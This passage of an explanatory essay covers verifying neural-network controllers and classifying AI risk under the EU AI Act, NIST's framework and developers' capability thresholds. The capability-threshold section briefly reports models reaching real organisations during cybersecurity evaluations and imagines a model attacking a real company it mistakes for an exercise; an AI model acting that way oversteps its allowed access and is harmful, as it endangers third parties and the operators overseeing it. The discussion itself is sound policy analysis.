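A flight is acceptable if L is at most 1. This permits a distance of up to 7.1 metres if the speed error is zero. The method divided the rectangle into 35 parts and found 30 of them acceptable, which cover 92.2% of the area. The highest bound in the other five was 2.33. Because the bounds can be too high, some flights from those five parts may also be acceptable.

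The second example is a flight from Earth to Mars that takes about 1,114 days. Here the limit applies to the spacecraft's speed relative to Mars when it enters the region where the planet's gravity dominates. The analysis produced 478 parts, and the smallest deviation from the planned start in certain directions led into a part that exceeded the limit. Evans and Armellin say one could argue the controller is inadequate for safe operation. They had set the limit at 10% above the highest speed in a sample of 10,000 optimal flights.

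For the 30 acceptable parts of the first example, the result covers every starting position, including those absent from the training data. It also covers the states that the spacecraft reaches on the way, so the network's errors cannot lead it into a situation outside the analysis. This is much stronger evidence than a held-out test provides, but it is slightly weaker than a strict proof because Evans and Armellin estimate the polynomial's error from the trend in its terms instead of deriving a guaranteed limit.

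Several assumptions lie outside the result:

- Only the starting position varies, while the starting velocity is fixed.
- The network receives the exact position and velocity, without sensor errors.
- The spacecraft moves as the equations predict, so a weak or stuck thruster is not covered.
- The network is smooth and small, with five hidden layers of 32 units. A ReLU network has kinks and does not fit the method.

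Engineers could extend the analysis to some of these, for instance by treating the starting velocity as another variable, though this would require more computation. The braking network is much harder to analyse because its input is a camera image. Two numbers describe the spacecraft's starting position, and engineers can draw the permitted region as a rectangle. To state the corresponding property for the vehicle, they would need a mathematical description of every possible image of a street with a pedestrian, including all variations in lighting, clothing, objects and animals.

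## Laws and developer policies that classify by use or capability

A regulator can classify a machine's risk without a list of the situations in which its network fails. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, classifies systems mainly by their intended use. Some AI developers classify a model by the most serious harm it could cause or help someone cause.

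### How the AI Act assigns its high-risk tier

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes the EU AI Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but a company can usually find its system's tier without estimating a probability.

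Article 6 puts two groups of AI systems in the high-risk tier. The first group is systems with a listed sensitive use in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The second is systems that are products, or safety components of products, such as lifts, toys and cars, if one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act covers the product and requires an outside body to assess it.

Much depends on the system's *intended purpose*, the use that the *provider* (the company responsible for the system) describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose includes the conditions of use, so it can overlap with an operational design domain (ODD).

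Classification under the Act does not depend only on the provider's intention. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold room or a higher bill.

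The guidelines count missed detections and false alarms as failures, even when the cause lies outside the product. A network that overlooks a pony would therefore have failed, although under ISO 26262 it may have worked as designed. The Commission names failure modes and their effects among the key evidence, so engineers still need part of the list they cannot complete. But one realistic dangerous failure is enough to qualify, and they don't have to find every scene that could trigger it. The guidelines are a non-binding draft from May 2026 and predate the amendments, which kept both ways of qualifying.

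Suppose two manufacturers sell gas boilers in which a network controls the burner. One network receives only temperature and pressure, and engineers have compared its commands with the physics over the whole range of those inputs. The other also uses a camera image of the flame, and nobody knows what it will command when soot covers the lens. Both networks are high-risk if a wrong command can cause a fire in either boiler and both boilers need an outside assessment.

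The difference matters when manufacturers have to show that they meet the requirements for that tier. The European Parliament and Council list "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that these requirements address, but not among the criteria for the tier itself.

### The duty to be robust

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers can achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends this aim to unexpected situations and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. A detector that shuts off the burner when the flame image looks unfamiliar would be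 one such mechanism.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match these legal terms to machine learning terms. They find that "robustness" in the Act corresponds to coping with distribution shift and noise, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. Soot on the boiler's camera therefore falls under robustness, and a sticker that someone puts on the lens to mislead the network falls under cybersecurity.

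They also read the Act's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" as a more specific rule than its requirement of "appropriate" robustness. It sounds stricter too, but providers must take the state of the art into account and may leave a residual risk if it is acceptable. The Act therefore does not require a network to handle every unfamiliar input, though the boiler's manufacturer must still justify the remaining risk.

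As Tamponi and colleagues point out, Article 15 contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy drops on altered data, which can be misleading.

| Network | Accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on sooty images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| B | 90% | 89% | 1 point |

Network B is more robust by this measure, although it makes more than twice as many errors on the sooty images. Nolte and colleagues warn that the choice of accuracy metric also affects the result. Here, a needless shutdown and a gas leak would lower overall accuracy by the same amount.

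Tamponi and colleagues propose that providers specify what must remain stable and which disturbances it must withstand. For the boiler, the gas supply might have to stay within safe limits despite soot, vibration and a different gas mixture. An engineer can test these conditions. A European technical report on neural networks instead defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite set of tests can show.

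They recommend adding sector-specific standards to the general ones, along with a shared collection of tests and experience. A boiler manufacturer could then look up how much soot to test with, but only if the people writing the standard had thought of soot.

The missing details matter because the Act relies on *harmonised standards*. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has accepted, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, European standards bodies are developing prEN 18229-2, a standard on accuracy and robustness. In practice, that standard could determine how much evidence providers need about how their systems handle unfamiliar inputs.

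Article 15 also has a rule on feedback loops, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty of accuracy may also require providers to address feedback in systems with fixed weights, such as a steering network that drifts off course.

### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Article 15 does not apply directly to the delivery vehicle's braking network, even if the network is high-risk. The Act divides product laws into two groups. The requirements apply directly to products in Section A, including lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances, although the Commission may limit those requirements that a product law already covers equally well. For products in Section B, including cars and aircraft, only a few articles apply, such as the classification rule and provisions on real-world testing. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery,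 which includes many industrial robots, from Section A to Section B.

The Act's requirements can still affect these products through the laws specific to them. When the Commission writes certain new aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's requirements into account. The Act adds similar instructions to the EU's vehicle laws. For machinery, the Commission must adopt safety requirements that reflect those of the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. This is a stronger obligation than taking them into account, because the resulting protection must be consistent with the Act's.

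Vehicle law will therefore set the binding rules on how the delivery vehicle handles unfamiliar inputs. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, so military rules such as MIL-STD-882E apply to a weapon's network instead.

The July amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply to the listed sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

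Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Once a company has sold one unit of a model, it can keep selling identical units under the same exemption. A boiler manufacturer that later retrains its network would have to determine whether the new weights are a significant change.

### When nobody can measure the risk

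The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and has no risk tiers. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST treats a risk that cannot be measured as unknown, rather than as high or low.

NIST asks organisations to document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and the limits on how far a system's results carry over to conditions other than those it was developed under. It also asks them to show that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond those limits, and to find ways to track risks for which no metric exists yet.

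Under NIST's framework, the delivery vehicle's manufacturer would record that q, the probability of a hazardous command in an unfamiliar situation, is unknown for strange objects. It would describe the streets and weather in its recordings, test the fallback, and collect reports of near misses after the vehicles enter service.

This is more honest than assuming that q is 0.001, but the manufacturer still doesn't know how much protection to install. NIST lets organisations and their regulators decide how much risk is tolerable, so two companies with the same gap in their evidence can make different decisions. One might follow the fault-tree practice of setting q to 1 and add an independent brake, while the other might accept the uncertainty and start deliveries. However, NIST says that if a system presents an unacceptable risk, such as imminent severe harm, developers should stop safely until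 they can manage the risk.

### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

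Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in February 2026, also uses capability thresholds, including one for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both companies write their own policies and can change what happens when a model crosses a threshold.

The AI Act also classifies some models by capability. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and stricter ones for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this stricter class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the delivery vehicle's small braking network took far fewer, but a wrong command from it could still kill a pedestrian.

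Developers can test for a dangerous capability without predicting everything a model will do. In a cybersecurity test, they give the model tools and a copy of a protected system, then check whether it can break in. A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model might have succeeded with a better tool or a differently worded instruction.

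The result is also weak evidence of how the model will use its ability in settings unlike the tests. A model that breaks into a practice system when asked might refuse to attack a real company, or might attack one because it mistakes the company's system for part of the exercise. A capability threshold covers the possible harm in either case, but it does not measure how likely such a mistake is.

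In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The company attributes this to misconfigured evaluations. One could interpret it as an out-of-distribution failure if the models' training had hardly covered exercises with access to real systems, but supporting that interpretation would require evidence about the training data as well as the incident.

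A model can also become safer in one use while moving into a higher risk class. A better driving model may overlook fewer ponies and so cause fewer crashes, but if it also becomes better at finding security flaws, it may cross a cybersecurity threshold. A weak model can stay below every threshold and still be dangerous in a vehicle because it cannot recognise a pony.

### A general-purpose robot with no declared ODD

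Suppose a company connects a general-purpose model to a wheeled robot arm, which the model controls using camera images and spoken requests. The company advertises the robot as a helper for any home or workplace and declares no operational design domain (ODD). Someone then asks the robot to clear the stove, where a pan of hot oil sits behind a toy.

| Approach | What the assessor needs to know | Result for the robot |
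|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based class | Where the robot works and what a wrong command could do there | No class without assumptions about its surroundings |
| AI Act tier | The intended purpose, the effects of a failure, and whether product law requires an outside assessment | High-risk if the legal conditions are met |
| Capability threshold | The most harmful things the model is able to do | The same class as for the model without an arm, unless the arm adds a relevant ability |

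The missing ODD is the biggest problem for a hazard analysis. Engineers can use the arm's mass and speed to calculate how hard it could hit someone, but even a slow arm can tip over a pan of oil. They also need to know how often people are nearby. A child may be within reach every day in a family home but never in a warehouse. They could assume the worst and assign the top class, but they would lack the evidence that class requires, as with the braking network.

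Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the company presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

However, the robot would not automatically be high-risk. The model is a safety component if its failure endangers people, as the pan of oil suggests, but it is high-risk only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment. The law requires one only for certain categories, including some machines whose safety functions use machine learning. If this robot has a conventional emergency stop and falls outside those categories, a failure of its model could scald someone even though the model is not classified as high-risk.

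The robot's manufacturer may also not be the company that developed the model. For high-risk systems in Section A products, the amended Act can require the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. It can disclose only what it knows, and it may not know about cases such as hot oil behind a toy.

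A developer can apply a capability threshold without an ODD. It can test the model before anyone attaches it to an arm, and require protection against theft or misuse that remains useful in every later product. This is the best argument for the approach, because a general-purpose model may have thousands of uses that its developer never sees. But scalding one person is far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the robot could be dangerous in a kitchen even if its model stays below every threshold.

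Classifying by use lets a regulator apply the same rule to many products and decide who must provide evidence before an accident happens. Retraining a system does not change its risk tier as long as its purpose, its possible consequences and the product rules stay the same. The tier does not distinguish a well-tested robot from a poorly tested one, so its value depends on the duties that come with it.

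Hazard-based classes work better when engineers can restrict the machine. Suppose the company limits the robot to moving sealed plastic boxes in a fenced area, and a conventional lock cuts the arm's power whenever someone opens the gate. Engineers then don't need to predict the model's commands to rate the remaining hazards and calculate how reliable the lock has to be. The narrower purpose might also change the robot's legal tier, but the model's capability class would stay the same.
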